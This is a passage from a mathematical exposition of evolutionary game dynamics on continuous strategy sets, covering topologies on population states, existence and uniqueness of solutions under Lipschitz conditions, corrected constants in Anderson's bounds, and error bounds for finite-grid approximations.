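| Change | Total variation | d_BL (= W₁ here) | Combined bound | Prokhorov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody moves to 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.01 |
| 1 per cent move to 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0067 | 0.01 |
| 10 per cent move to 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.1 |

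In the last row, the Prokhorov distance is ten times d_BL. If a share ε of the players moves a distance ε, the Prokhorov distance is ε and d_BL is ε². The same sequences converge in both metrics, but the rates can be very different, so a bound in one cannot be turned into a bound in the other by changing only the constant.

### From the strong to the weak topology

A topology on the set of population states determines which states count as close to a given state. Game theorists call the topology based on total variation the strong topology and the one based on weak convergence the weak topology. Immanuel Bomze used the strong topology in his 1990 and 1991 papers, which laid much of the foundation for the replicator dynamic on infinite strategy sets.

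Oechssler and Riedel kept the total variation distance in 2001 and gave two reasons. The first is biological. If a share ε of a population mutates, the new population is within 2ε of the old one, whatever strategies the mutants play. Two homogeneous populations with different strategies are far apart because every member would have to mutate to turn one into the other, which would be very rare. This reasoning suits mutation, but is less reasonable for firms that all raise their prices by a cent when costs go up.

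The second reason is mathematical and still applies. In the strong topology, the replicator equation makes sense for any bounded payoff function f, while the weak topology requires f to be continuous. The payoff function in the war of attrition is not continuous. With V = 2, a player who holds out until 1.005 earns 1 if everybody else gives up at time 1, but loses 1.005 if everybody else gives up at 1.01. The two populations are only 0.01 apart in d_BL, but the payoff changes by more than 2. In continuous Hawk–Dove, by contrast, no payoff changes by more than three times the d_BL distance between the populations.

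The main argument for the weak topology is that populations can converge in it when they do not converge in the strong one. Suppose that a firm charging a price s between 0 and 1 earns −(s − 0.5)², whatever other firms charge, and that prices are evenly spread at first. Under the replicator dynamic, the density at time t is proportional to e^(−t(s − 0.5)²), a bell curve around 0.5 that narrows over time. The average distance from 0.5, which equals d_BL between the population and a point mass at 0.5, is about 0.08 at t = 50 and 0.008 at t = 5,000. But the share of firms that charge exactly 0.5 is always zero, so the total variation distance is 2 at all times.

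Oechssler and Riedel (2001) call a state weakly attracting if populations that start close to it in total variation converge to it weakly. Their 2002 follow-up, *On the Dynamic Foundation of Evolutionary Stability in Continuous Models*, uses the weak topology for the starting states as well. Many more populations then count as close, so stability is harder to prove. Oechssler and Riedel show that none of the existing static tests for evolutionary stability is sufficient, and propose a stronger one, evolutionary robustness.

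Eshel and Sansone (2003), in *Evolutionary and dynamic stability in continuous population games*, showed that whether a strategy counts as stable can depend on the choice of distance. Bomze had proved that a condition called strong uninvadability makes a strategy x* stable in the strong topology. Eshel and Sansone point out that this result ensures convergence only if nearly everybody plays exactly x* at the start. If players start with small deviations from x*, the population may not converge to it, however small the deviations are.

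A simple game shows how stability can depend on the choice of distance. Let strategies lie between −1 and 1, and let strategy x earn 3xy − x² against y. If everybody plays 0, any other strategy earns less. If more than two-thirds of the players use exactly 0, strategy 0 earns more than the population average, and under the replicator dynamic the population converges weakly to 0. Suppose instead that players start evenly spread between 0 and 0.02. The best reply to an average of m is 1.5m, so players with higher strategies tend to do better, and the population ends up concentrated at 0.02. This population started only 0.01 away from the point mass at 0 in d_BL, but at the maximum distance in total variation, so its failure to return does not count against stability in the strong topology.

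Eshel and Sansone propose a third option, the maximum shift topology. Under it, a population is within ε of x* if x* is among the strategies in use and no player's strategy is more than ε away from it. For one-dimensional strategies, they find a fairly simple necessary and sufficient condition for stability in this sense.

Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel (2005), in *Stability of the Replicator Equation*, prefer the weak topology because it treats two homogeneous populations as close when their strategies are close. They often combine it with Eshel and Sansone's limit on individual deviations, which excludes populations where a few players use distant strategies.

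They also summarise a result by Cressman and Hofbauer from the same year about continuously stable strategies. At such a strategy, nobody gains by deviating alone, and if the whole population shifts slightly away, individuals gain by taking small steps back towards it. Cressman and Hofbauer showed that, for one-dimensional strategies, this condition is necessary for stability under the replicator dynamic, and sufficient if the population starts nearby with suitable strategies in use.

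Changing the payoff in the example to 1.5xy − x² shows why the last requirement matters. The best reply to m is now 0.75m, and 0 is continuously stable. A population that starts evenly spread between 0 and 0.02 converges to 0. But if players use only 0 and 0.02, and more than two-thirds start at 0.02, then 0.02 earns more and spreads to the whole population. Switching from 0.02 to 0 would lower a player's payoff. A smaller decrease would raise it, but nobody uses the strategies in between.

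Anderson, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets*, report that many later papers on the replicator dynamic consider weak convergence the most appropriate kind, because it takes account of the distances between strategies. It also has the technical advantage that, on a compact S, every sequence of population states has a weakly convergent subsequence. The same is not true in total variation, where the point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all at distance 2 from each other, although they converge weakly to the point mass at 0.

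Cressman and colleagues still use the strong topology, defining the time derivative in the replicator equation with the total variation norm, but they study stability in the weak topology. The combination is consistent. Over a short time only a small share of players switches, so the population moves only a short way even in total variation. Over a long time, however, it may approach a point mass in the weak topology without converging to it in total variation.

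## Checking the Lipschitz conditions for a unique solution

On a continuum of strategies, the mean dynamic is a differential equation for a probability measure, and writing it down does not guarantee that it has a solution, or only one. The usual proof has four steps:

1. Check that payoffs are bounded and Lipschitz in the population state.
2. Check that switch rates are Lipschitz in the payoff gain.
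3. Conclude that the right-hand side of the equation is Lipschitz in total variation, and apply the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which then gives exactly one solution.
4. Show that this solution remains a probability measure, with no negative shares and a total of one.

### Payoffs and switch rates

For the first step, we need a number K with |F_μ(s)| ≤ K for every strategy and state, and a number K_F with

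|F_μ(s) − F_ν(s)| ≤ K_F ‖μ − ν‖_TV.

In games with random matching, F_μ(s) = ∫ f(s, s′) dμ(s′). If |f| never exceeds M_f, both inequalities hold with K = K_F = M_f, even if f is not continuous. For example, the continuous Hawk–Dove game has f(s, s′) = 1 + s − s′ − 2ss′, which lies between −1 and 2, so M_f = 2. A payoff that rises with the square root of the share of people using some technology would not be Lipschitz, because the square root has infinite slope at zero.

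For the second step, take an impartial pairwise-comparison protocol with switch rate φ_s′(F_μ(s′) − F_μ(s)), and suppose that

|φ_s′(a) − φ_s′(b)| ≤ L′|a − b|.

Smith's rule has L′ = 1. Gains never exceed 2K, and the rate is zero when the gain is zero, so no switch rate exceeds M = 2L′K. When the population moves from μ to ν, the payoffs of the current strategy and the candidate can each change by at most K_F‖μ − ν‖_TV, possibly in opposite directions. The rate therefore changes by at most L_φ‖μ − ν‖_TV, with L_φ = 2L′K_F.

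### The Lipschitz constants of the two dynamics

Let V(μ) be the right-hand side of the mean dynamic. To measure it in total variation, take a test function g with values between −1 and 1. Each switch from s to s′ replaces g(s) by g(s′), so

∫ g dV(μ) = ∫∫ (g(s′) − g(s)) φ_μ(s, s′) dλ(s′) dμ(s),

where φ_μ is the switch rate at the payoffs F_μ.

Now compare two states μ and ν at distance δ. Replacing φ_μ by φ_ν changes each rate by at most L_φδ. The factor g(s′) − g(s) is at most 2 in size, so the integral changes by at most 2L_φδ. Replacing the players' distribution μ by ν comes next. The inner integral over s′ lies between −2M and 2M, so this adds at most 2Mδ. The Lipschitz constant of V is therefore at most

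Λ = 2M + 2L_φ.

Under imitation the reference measure is the population state, so it changes too, which adds another 2Mδ and gives a Lipschitz constant of 4M + 2L_φ. For the replicator dynamic, a direct calculation gives a smaller constant because it uses only the net flow. A strategy's growth rate is F_μ(s) − F̄_μ, which lies between −2K and 2K. When the state changes by δ, the payoff changes by at most K_Fδ and the average by at most (K_F + K)δ. Adding the growth-rate bound 2K to these two coefficients gives Λ = 3K + 2K_F.

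| | General game | Random matching | Hawk–Dove, by formula | Hawk–Dove, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's rule | 4K + 4K_F | 8M_f | 16 | 4 |
| Replicator | 3K + 2K_F | 5M_f | 10 | 2.5 |

The last column uses the Hawk–Dove payoffs. The gain from switching is (s′ − s)(1 − 2m), where m is the population average, so it never exceeds 1, although the general bound is 4.

### The Picard–Lindelöf argument

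Take any continuous path m(t) that starts at the initial state μ(0), for instance the path that never moves, and compute a new one:

m_new(t) = μ(0) + ∫₀ᵗ V(m(s)) ds.

A solution is a path that this operation leaves unchanged. If two paths are never more than D apart up to time τ, the operation produces paths that are at most ΛτD apart. With τ = 1/(2Λ), each application at least halves the distance between paths, so repeating the operation converges to a solution. There cannot be two different solutions up to time τ, because the operation would have to leave both unchanged while at least halving the distance between them.

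This gives a unique solution up to time τ, which is 1/8 for Smith's rule in Hawk–Dove. We can then repeat the argument from the state reached at τ. Because Λ is the same at every state, the intervals do not shrink, so the solution extends to all times.

Convergence requires a complete space, in which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to each other has a limit. Under the total variation norm, the signed measures, which may assign negative values to some sets, form a complete normed vector space, called a Banach space, so the textbook version of the theorem applies there. Probability measures are only a subset of this space, and the intermediate paths in the procedure above may leave that subset.

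### Keeping the shares non-negative

With finitely many strategies, the standard proof extends V beyond the simplex by giving each outside point the value of V at the nearest population state. Anderson and colleagues explain that this fails for measures because the nearest state may not be unique. For example, every probability measure is at total variation distance 1 from the zero measure.

Oechssler and Riedel solved the problem for the replicator dynamic in their 1998 working paper. They show that if a strategy's payoff advantage over the average is bounded and Lipschitz on all signed measures of norm up to 2, the right-hand side has a bounded Lipschitz extension to the whole space. That gives a unique solution, possibly with negative shares. They then prove that a solution starting at a probability measure stays among the probability measures, and that its density relative to the starting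 population is

exp(∫₀ᵗ (F_μ(r)(s) − F̄_μ(r)) dr),

where μ(r) is the population state at time r. An exponential is never negative, and it is never zero either, so this is also the continuum version of the rule that the replicator dynamic neither introduces strategies nor removes them in finite time.

The players' alarm clocks offer another way, which covers pairwise comparison as well. Let each clock ring at rate M, the upper bound on switch rates, and let

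Φ(μ) = μ + V(μ)/M.

This is the distribution that results if every player in state μ revises exactly once. It is a probability measure: the outflow from a set B is at most Mμ(B), so dividing it by M removes no more than the players who are there, and V(μ) moves players without changing their total. The mean dynamic becomes μ̇ = M(Φ(μ) − μ), and a path solves it exactly when

μ(t) = e^(−Mt) μ(0) + ∫₀ᵗ M e^(−M(t−s)) Φ(μ(s)) ds.

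The first term represents players whose clock has not rung by time t, and the integral covers the others, grouped by the time of their last ring. The weights add up to one, so inserting any path of probability measures on the right gives an average of probability measures, which is itself a probability measure. As before, repeating this operation brings paths closer together over short intervals. The limit is also a path of probability measures, because limits in total variation preserve non-negative shares and a total of one. The third and fourth steps of the proof then need no extension to signed measures.

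### The published existence theorems

For the replicator dynamic, Bomze had assumed that a strategy's payoff advantage is Lipschitz in the population state. Oechssler and Riedel showed in 2001 that in pairwise encounters a bounded, measurable payoff function is enough to guarantee a unique solution. Their strategy sets are subsets of n-dimensional space and need not be compact.

Cheung (2014), in *Pairwise comparison dynamics for games with continuous strategy space*, proved that pairwise-comparison dynamics are well defined under mild Lipschitz conditions. Yoshioka's proof, which is based on Cheung's, requires that switch rates have an upper bound and that the rates at any two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the total variation distance between those states. Both requirements apply to signed measures of norm up to 2, a larger set that contains the probability measures. The proof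 first shows that a unique solution exists in this larger set, then uses the conservation of total mass to show that the solution is a probability measure.

*Imitative dynamics for games with continuous strategy space* (Cheung, 2016) studies a wider class of imitation rules that includes the replicator dynamic. These rules must satisfy payoff monotonicity, which roughly means that strategies with higher payoffs grow faster. Cheung defines this condition through densities and considers an earlier definition by Oechssler and Riedel too strong. For imitation rules whose switch rates depend on payoff gains, the constant 4M + 2L_φ is enough to guarantee a unique solution.

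Yoshioka's theorem covers the generalised replicator equation, in which players copy at rate C(a) when the gain is a. Payoffs must be bounded and Lipschitz in total variation, but C only has to be Lipschitz on each bounded range of gains. This allows C(a) = e^a − 1, whose slope is unbounded, because the gains in any given game are bounded. In Hawk–Dove no gain exceeds 1, so the slope stays below 2.8. The general bound of 4 on gains would only keep the slope below 55. The solution would still be unique, but any error bound based on that figure would be far too pessimistic.

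A related model by Cleveland and Ackleh lets the total population grow or shrink and includes mutation. Birth and death rates must be continuous in the strategy and locally Lipschitz in population size. The solution is again unique, differentiable in total variation and continuous in the weak topology.

### Anderson's stronger conditions

Uniqueness is only half of well-posedness. Grönwall's inequality also gives continuous dependence on the initial state:

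‖μ(t) − ν(t)‖_TV ≤ e^(Λt) ‖μ(0) − ν(0)‖_TV.

For two populations in which everybody plays 0.50 and 0.51 respectively, this bound is useless, because they already start at the maximum distance. A useful statement about them needs the bounded-Lipschitz metric, and Anderson imposes conditions suited to it. In his 2025 paper the switch rate φ_μ(s, s′) must satisfy:

- φ_μ(s, s′) ≤ M for all strategies and states;
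- a change of the current strategy s by a distance d changes the rate by at most L₁d;
- a change of the candidate s′ by a distance d changes the rate by at most L₂d;
- a change of the state from μ to ν changes the rate by at most L₃ d_BL(μ, ν).

The conditions apply only to payoffs that the game can produce. Smith's rule can therefore meet them, even though its switch rate would be unbounded if payoff gains were unbounded.

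The last condition is stronger than its counterpart in total variation because d_BL is never larger than the total variation distance and is often much smaller. A game fails this condition if payoffs change abruptly when everybody shifts strategy slightly.

For random matching, suppose that |f| ≤ M_f and that f changes by at most L_f times the distance when either of its arguments changes. Then

|F_μ(s) − F_ν(s)| ≤ max{M_f, L_f} d_BL(μ, ν),

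because f(s, ·) divided by this maximum is one of the test functions that define d_BL. For fixed μ, the payoff F_μ(s) is Lipschitz in s with constant L_f. If players respond to a given gain in the same way for every candidate, the constants follow:

- M = 2L′M_f, because a gain is the difference between two payoffs of size at most M_f;
- L₁ = L₂ = L′L_f, because moving one strategy changes one of the two payoffs;
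- L₃ = 2L′ max{M_f, L_f}, because a change of state may move both payoffs.

For Hawk–Dove with Smith's rule, L_f = 3, and the formulas give M = 4, L₁ = L₂ = 3 and L₃ = 6. Bounding the gain (s′ − s)(1 − 2m) directly gives smaller constants, M = L₁ = L₂ = 1 and L₃ = 2.

### Two corrections to the constants

Anderson's proof prints a different bound, M = ½ sup‖F‖, where sup‖F‖ is the largest absolute payoff over all strategies and states. The proof correctly bounds the gain by 2 sup‖F‖, but then loses the protocol's Lipschitz constant L′ on the way and ends with a factor of ½ instead of 2. The bound should be

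M = 2L′ sup‖F‖.

For example, if each strategy s between 0 and 1 always earns s − ½, the largest absolute payoff is ½, so the printed bound is ¼. But a player who considers switching from strategy 0 to strategy 1 would gain 1, and so switches at rate 1 under Smith's rule, which equals the corrected bound. In Hawk–Dove the printed value happens to be right, since sup‖F‖ is 2 and the largest rate is 1.

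The proof also sets L₂ = L′L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of payoffs in the strategy. This is correct for Smith's rule, but an impartial protocol may respond differently to different candidates, so changing the candidate can change the response as well as the gain. Suppose strategy s earns s, so L = 1, and players switch from s to a candidate s′ at rate (1 + s′)[s′ − s]_+. For a fixed candidate, the rate rises at most twice as fast as the gain, so L′L = 2. But for a player at 0 the rate is s′ + s′², whose slope at s′ = 1 is 3, which is greater than L′L. If L′ instead bounds the response to changes in both the candidate and the gain, with the two changes added together, then L₂ = L′(1 + L) is large enough.

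Neither slip affects Anderson's theorems, which require only that finite constants exist. Anyone who wants a numerical error bound should use the corrected values.

### A unique solution from the same conditions

Anderson assumes throughout that the mean dynamic has a unique, weakly continuous solution, but for a fixed reference measure his conditions already imply this. Since d_BL never exceeds the total variation distance, L₃ can replace L_φ, and V is Lipschitz in total variation with constant at most 2M + 2L₃. The rate is also continuous in both strategies, so the integrals are well defined. The Picard–Lindelöf argument and the alarm-clock formula then give exactly one path of probability measures, which is continuous in total variation and therefore weakly continuous. The same argument works under imitation, with constant 4M + 2L₃.

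To get continuous dependence in d_BL, repeat the earlier comparison with test functions g that also have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Changing the rates contributes at most 2L₃ d_BL(μ, ν). For the change of players, consider

h(s) = ∫ (g(s′) − g(s)) φ_ν(s, s′) dλ(s′).

Its absolute value is at most 2M. Moving s by a distance d changes g(s) by at most d and the switch rate by at most L₁d, so h is Lipschitz with constant M + 2L₁. Grönwall's inequality now gives

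d_BL(μ(t), ν(t)) ≤ e^(Kt) d_BL(μ(0), ν(0)), with K = 2L₃ + max{2M, M + 2L₁}.

Here K is the growth constant, not the payoff bound used earlier. L₂ does not appear in K because both populations draw candidates from the same fixed distribution. Under imitation they draw from different distributions, which adds max{2M, M + 2L₂} to K. Anderson needs L₂ for fixed reference measures too, because his approximation theorem also replaces λ with a distribution on a grid.

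In Hawk–Dove under Smith's rule, the constants from the general formulas give K = 22, while those computed from the actual gain give K = 7. After one unit of time, the worst-case growth factor e^(Kt) is about 3.6 billion in the first case and about 1,100 in the second. If two populations start 0.00001 apart, the smaller factor guarantees that they are still within 0.011 of each other, while the larger factor gives a bound too large to be informative.

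### A population that may leave at any moment

If the switch rate is not Lipschitz in the gain, the equation can have many solutions from one initial state. Take a coordination game in which two players each earn 1 if they choose the same strategy, A or B, and 0 otherwise. Let x be the share of A-players. A-players earn x on average and B-players earn 1 − x, so the payoff difference is y = 2x − 1. Suppose players switch at rate √[gain]_+. This is a sign-preserving pairwise-comparison protocol, so the rest points of the resulting dynamic are exactly the Nash equilibria.

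When y is positive, B-players switch to A at rate √y, which gives ẋ = (1 − x)√y. Since 2(1 − x) = 1 − y,

ẏ = (1 − y)√y.

Now let half the population use each strategy, so that y(0) = 0. One solution is y = 0 forever. Another is

y(t) = tanh²(t/2),

whose derivative is tanh(t/2)(1 − tanh²(t/2)) = √y(1 − y), as required. The population can also wait until any time c and then follow tanh²((t − c)/2), and by symmetry it can leave towards B instead. At t = 2, the share of A-players may be anything from 21 to 79 per cent. The even split is a Nash equilibrium and a rest point, yet the equation does not imply that a population there stays there.

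The cause is the infinite slope of the square root at zero. A gain of 0.0001 produces a switch rate of 0.01, a hundred times as large, and the ratio grows without limit as the gain shrinks. The time to go from a tiny y to a fixed larger value therefore stays bounded as the starting value tends to zero. Under Smith's rule, ẏ = (1 − y)y, and this time tends to infinity.

The next table gives the time the mean dynamic takes to reach 75 per cent A-players when the population starts with one more A-player than half.

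| Number of players | Square-root rule | Smith's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.67 | 6.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.76 | 13.1 |

As the population grows, the effect of a single extra player shrinks under Smith's rule but persists under the square-root rule. Under the square-root rule, we therefore cannot predict what a large population will do from initial shares known only to finite accuracy. Imitation does not remove this problem, because near the even split it only multiplies √y by a nearly constant factor.

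Without a Lipschitz condition, a continuous right-hand side still guarantees at least one solution when there are finitely many strategies, by Peano's theorem, which does not extend to infinite-dimensional spaces in general. The solution may also be unique in a particular game. In the two-strategy Hawk–Dove game under the square-root rule, ẋ is a decreasing function of the share of Hawks, so two solutions can never move apart and each initial state has only one solution forward in time. Starting with no Hawks, the population reaches the equilibrium after π/2, or about 1.57, time units and stays there, whereas under Smith's rule it only approaches the equilibrium. Solutions under the square-root rule are not unique backward in time, since a population at equilibrium may have arrived at any earlier time.

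### Exact best responses

If players always switch to a strategy with the highest payoff, the switch rate jumps whenever the best strategy changes. With finitely many strategies, a solution still exists if players may choose any mixture of tied best responses, but it may not be unique, as in Sandholm's coordination game.

The logit protocol smooths the jump in best response. If every payoff changes by at most ε, the distribution of logit choices changes by at most ε/η in total variation, where η is the noise parameter. The right-hand side is therefore Lipschitz with constant at most 1 + K_F/η. *The Continuous Logit Dynamic and Price Dispersion* (Lahkar and Riedel, 2014) establishes existence, uniqueness and continuity of solutions for continuous strategy sets. As η falls to zero, the protocol approaches exact best response and the Lipschitz constant grows without limit.

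Zusai keeps exact optimisation but lets players differ in their payoffs. Each player's behaviour still jumps, but at different population states for different players. He requires that the share of players whose best response changes be at most a fixed multiple of the distance the population state moves. Together with Lipschitz payoffs and bounded switch rates, this condition gives a unique solution for finitely many strategies and a continuum of player types.

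In the coordination game, for example, let each player add a personal bonus for A to the payoff difference, with bonuses spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Near the even split, the share of players who prefer A is 10x − 4.5. If revising players switch to their preferred strategy and each revises at rate 1, then

ẋ = (10x − 4.5) − x = 9(x − ½).

This is Lipschitz, and a population with exactly half its players on A stays there. But this equilibrium is unstable. A deviation of one in a million grows to 0.05 in about 1.2 time units, so the equilibrium prediction is well defined but of little practical use.

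### Payoffs that jump

Payoffs may also jump when strategies cross a threshold or coincide, as in the war of attrition and in anticoordination games, where a player loses by making exactly the same choice as others. If such payoffs are bounded, the total variation argument still gives a unique solution for both the replicator dynamic and Smith's rule. However, Anderson's conditions fail, so they no longer guarantee that populations close in d_BL stay close for a while.

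In Yoshioka's energy-management example, each user chooses an energy use s between 0 and 1, which is worth 2√s to the user. The price per unit is 1.25(1 + 1.25h), where h is the share of users at or above a threshold of 0.5. Payoffs are bounded, so the replicator dynamic has a unique solution. But if everybody moves from 0.499 to 0.5, the price jumps from 1.25 to 2.81.

Suppose that half the users start at 0.2 and half at 0.5. The heavier users do better only while they make up less than 31 per cent of the population, so their share falls from 50 to 31 per cent and stays there. If the heavier users start at 0.499 instead, the higher price never applies, so they always do better and eventually everybody uses 0.499. The two populations start 0.0005 apart in d_BL and end up about 0.21 apart. A regulator who could measure energy use only to within 0.001 could not tell which of the two outcomes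 to expect.

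## Replacing a continuum of strategies with a finite grid

Even when the mean dynamic on a continuum has a unique solution, a computer can rarely calculate it exactly. Over a fixed time interval, the finite-strategy approximation comes close to that solution if the number of strategies n is large enough, but the n required in general proofs is very different from the n needed in actual games.

### Building the n equations

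The modeller makes three choices:

1. n strategies s_1, …, s_n from the strategy set S;
2. weights λ_n(s_1), …, λ_n(s_n) that add up to one and replace the reference measure λ;
3. initial shares x_1(0), …, x_n(0) that replace the initial state μ(0).

The game and the protocol stay the same. The payoff of s_i at shares x is what s_i earns in the original game when a share x_j of the population plays each s_j and nobody plays anything else. Inserting the discrete distributions into the mean dynamic turns its integrals into sums:

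ẋ_i = λ_n(s_i) Σ_j x_j φ(s_j, s_i) − x_i Σ_j λ_n(s_j) φ(s_i, s_j).

Everyone starts with one of the chosen strategies, and every candidate strategy drawn from λ_n is also one of them, so these n equations describe the whole population at all times.

A simple grid on [0, 1] consists of the midpoints of n cells of equal width. Each midpoint is assigned the weight that λ gives to its cell and the share of players who start in that cell. Three cells work reasonably well in continuous Hawk–Dove under Smith's rule with uniform λ. Suppose everybody starts at s = 1/6, so that a player who moves from s to s′ gains (2/3)(s′ − s). On the grid 1/6, 1/2, 5/6, players move to 1/2 at rate 0.074 and to 5/6 at rate 0.148. They therefore leave 1/6 at a total rate of 0.222, compared with 0.231 on the continuum.

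Equal weights are wrong if the points are unevenly spaced. With s_i = (i/n)², half of the points lie below 0.25, so under equal weights half of all candidates would come from the lowest quarter of the interval. As n grows, the solutions would converge to solutions of the dynamic for a different reference measure. Setting each weight equal to the width of its cell prevents this.

Solving the equations numerically introduces a time-step error. The simplest solver, forward Euler, replaces x by x + Δt·ẋ. If no switch rate exceeds M and Δt is at most 1/M, no strategy can lose more players in one step than it has, so the shares stay non-negative. The finite-difference scheme that Yoshioka uses for the generalised replicator equation also keeps the shares non-negative and preserves their total, under certain conditions.

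### Regular grids and random samples

The midpoint grid moves mass by at most 1/(2n), so the distances d_BL(λ, λ_n) and d_BL(μ(0), μ_n(0)) are at most 1/(2n) for any λ and any initial state. For uniform distributions, they are 1/(4n).

Anderson mentions the alternative of drawing s_1, …, s_n independently from λ and giving each the weight 1/n. By the law of large numbers, λ_n then converges weakly to λ with probability one, and the empirical distribution of a sample from μ(0) likewise converges to the initial state μ(0). This method does not use the geometry of the strategy set, so it also works on sets without an obvious grid.

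On an interval, random sampling is much less efficient than using midpoints. For the uniform distribution on [0, 1], the average distance between a large sample of n strategies and the true distribution is about 0.31/√n. With 100 strategies, that is 0.031, compared with 0.0025 for midpoints. A random sample needs about 15,700 strategies to do as well as 100 midpoints.

The advantage of a regular grid over random sampling shrinks as strategies gain dimensions. If a strategy consists of k numbers between 0 and 1, a grid with n points has an error of order n^(−1/k), and random samples have an error of the same order when k is at least 3. In ten dimensions, a grid also needs 1,024 points to have just two values in each dimension, while a random sample can have any size.

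### The theorem for a fixed reference measure

Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma (2024), in *Evolutionary Games and the Replicator Dynamics*, proved approximation results for the replicator dynamic and listed as an open question whether other dynamics allow something similar. Anderson's Theorem 1 answers it for a broad class. Suppose that switch rates satisfy his regularity conditions, with constants M, L₁, L₂ and L₃, and that the reference measures do not change over time. If λ_n converges weakly to λ and μ_n(0) converges weakly to μ(0), then for every T

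max over t ≤ T of d_BL(μ_n(t), μ(t)) → 0 as n → ∞.

The approximating distributions need not be discrete, so the theorem also applies when a modeller has only an estimate of how players encounter candidate strategies.

For the proof, let D(t) be the distance between μ(t) and μ_n(t), and let δ be the distance between λ and λ_n. Take a test function g with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most 1. Its average in the population changes through inflow, which adds g at the new strategy, and outflow, which removes g at the old one:

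inflow = ∫∫ g(s′) φ(s, s′) dμ(s) dλ(s′),
outflow = ∫∫ g(s) φ(s, s′) dλ(s′) dμ(s).

We can get from the continuum to the approximation by replacing the switch rates, the distribution of players and the distribution of candidates one at a time. The table shows the most each replacement can change the two terms.

| Replacement | Change in inflow | Change in outflow |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rates | L₃D | L₃D |
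| Players, μ by μ_n | max{L₁, M}·D | (L₁ + M)D |
| Candidates, λ by λ_n | (L₂ + M)δ | max{L₂, M}·δ |

The first row follows from the definition of L₃. The other rows use the fact that d_BL bounds differences in the averages of bounded Lipschitz functions. In the inflow, only φ depends on the player's current strategy, and it is at most M and has Lipschitz constant L₁. The candidate strategy enters through the product g(s′)φ(s, s′), which is also at most M but has Lipschitz constant L₂ + M, because both g and φ vary with s′. In the outflow, g is evaluated at the current strategy instead, so the product appears in the other row.

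Anderson rounds the coefficients of D and δ up to a common constant,

K = max{2L₃ + 3 max{L₁, M}, 3 max{L₂, M}},

and gets

D(t) ≤ D(0) + K ∫₀ᵗ (D(r) + δ) dr.

Grönwall's inequality, applied to D + δ, gives

D(t) ≤ (D(0) + δ)e^(KT) − δ for all t ≤ T.

For fixed T, the factor e^(KT) does not depend on n, so the right-hand side tends to zero as D(0) and δ do. Anderson describes his result as asymptotic and leaves explicit convergence rates to future work, but this inequality gives a rate whenever D(0) and δ are known.

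### Numbers for Smith's rule

Take Smith's rule on [0, 1] with uniform λ and random matching. Suppose that |f| ≤ 1 and that changing either argument of f by a distance d changes the payoff by at most d. Strategies are at most 1 apart, so no gain exceeds 1 and M = 1. The other constants are L₁ = L₂ = 1 and L₃ = 2, which gives K = 4 + 3 = 7.

If the population also starts evenly spread and the grid consists of n midpoints, then D(0) = δ = 1/(4n), and the error is at most

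(2e^(7T) − 1)/(4n).

This is 548/n at T = 1 and about 601,000/n at T = 2. Since d_BL never exceeds 1 on this interval, the bound is uninformative at T = 1 with fewer than 548 strategies. For the bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the grid needs about 55,000 strategies at T = 1 and 60 million at T = 2.

The bound is so large because the proof uses the worst case for each factor separately: a change in g of up to 2 per switch, and every switch at the maximum rate. On [0, 1], however, a switch over a distance r changes g by at most r and happens at a rate of at most r, because the gain is at most r. Short switches therefore contribute little, and most switches cannot be long.

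Using these facts gives a much better bound. The average change of g for players at s is governed by

h(s) = ∫ (g(s′) − g(s)) φ(s, s′) ds′.

When the state changes by D, each payoff changes by at most D and each gain by at most 2D. The average distance from s to a uniformly drawn candidate is at most 1/2, so the effect on h is at most 2D × 1/2 = D. Replacing the players adds at most D again, because moving s changes both g(s) and the rate, each with an effect of at most the average distance 1/2, and so h has Lipschitz constant at most 1. Replacing the candidates adds at most 2δ, since the integrand has Lipschitz constant at most 2 in s′. Together,

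D(t) ≤ D(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (2D(r) + 2δ) dr,

and the exponent falls from 7T to 2T. With midpoints and a uniform start, the error is now at most (2e^(2T) − 1)/(4n).

| Uniform start, n midpoints | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson's inequality | 548/n | 601,000/n |
| Bound with distances on [0, 1] | 3.4/n | 27/n |
| Actual error if strategy s always earns s | about 0.25/n | about 0.25/n |

In the game of the last row, the flow from one cell to another depends only on the distance between the average positions in the two cells. As long as the density of players is smooth, the average position in a cell differs from its midpoint by order 1/n². The grid therefore gets each cell's share almost exactly right, and nearly all the error comes from placing players at the midpoint instead of spreading them over the cell. That error is 1/(4n), the same as at the start.

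Errors do grow in games that push a population away from a rest point, though often much more slowly than the bounds allow. Let f(s, s′) = (s − ½)(2s′ − 1), so that high strategies do well when the average m is above ½ and low strategies do well when it is below. The uniform distribution is a rest point under Smith's rule, because at m = ½ every strategy earns the same. If m is slightly above ½, a player who moves from s to s′ gains (s′ − s)(2m − 1), and the average rises at rate

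(2m − 1) ∫∫ [s′ − s]²_+ ds′ ds = (2m − 1)/12.

The deviation m − ½ therefore grows at first like e^(t/6), by 18 per cent in one time unit, whereas e^7 is about 1,100.

The choice of grid matters in this game. The midpoints average exactly ½, so the grid population stays at rest, as it should. A random sample of 100 strategies typically has an average about 0.03 from ½, so the population drifts, and the deviation roughly doubles in five time units. A larger sample reduces the initial deviation, in line with the theorem, but for any given sample the population eventually moves far from the uniform distribution.

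### The replicator dynamic needs its own argument

Under the replicator dynamic, the reference measures are the population states μ(t) and μ_n(t), which change over time. Anderson remarks that his theorem extends to changing reference measures if λ_n(t) converges weakly to λ(t) at every time t. Applying this remark to the replicator dynamic is circular, because it requires μ_n(t) to converge weakly to μ(t), which is what the theorem is supposed to prove.

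The estimates in the proof still hold, and setting δ equal to D(t) in the table closes the gap. In the example above, the coefficients of D and δ before rounding are 7 and 3, so D grows at most like e^(10t). A direct argument gives a much smaller exponent.

The replicator dynamic has the right-hand side (F_μ − F̄_μ)μ, where F̄_μ is the average payoff. Write ḡ_μ for the average of g. Then

d/dt ∫ g dμ = ∫ g(F_μ − F̄_μ) dμ = ∫ (g − ḡ_μ)F_μ dμ,

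which is the covariance between g and the payoff. The average of g rises if players with high values of g tend to earn more.

Now compare two populations μ and ν at distance d, on [0, 1] and with the same assumptions about f as before.

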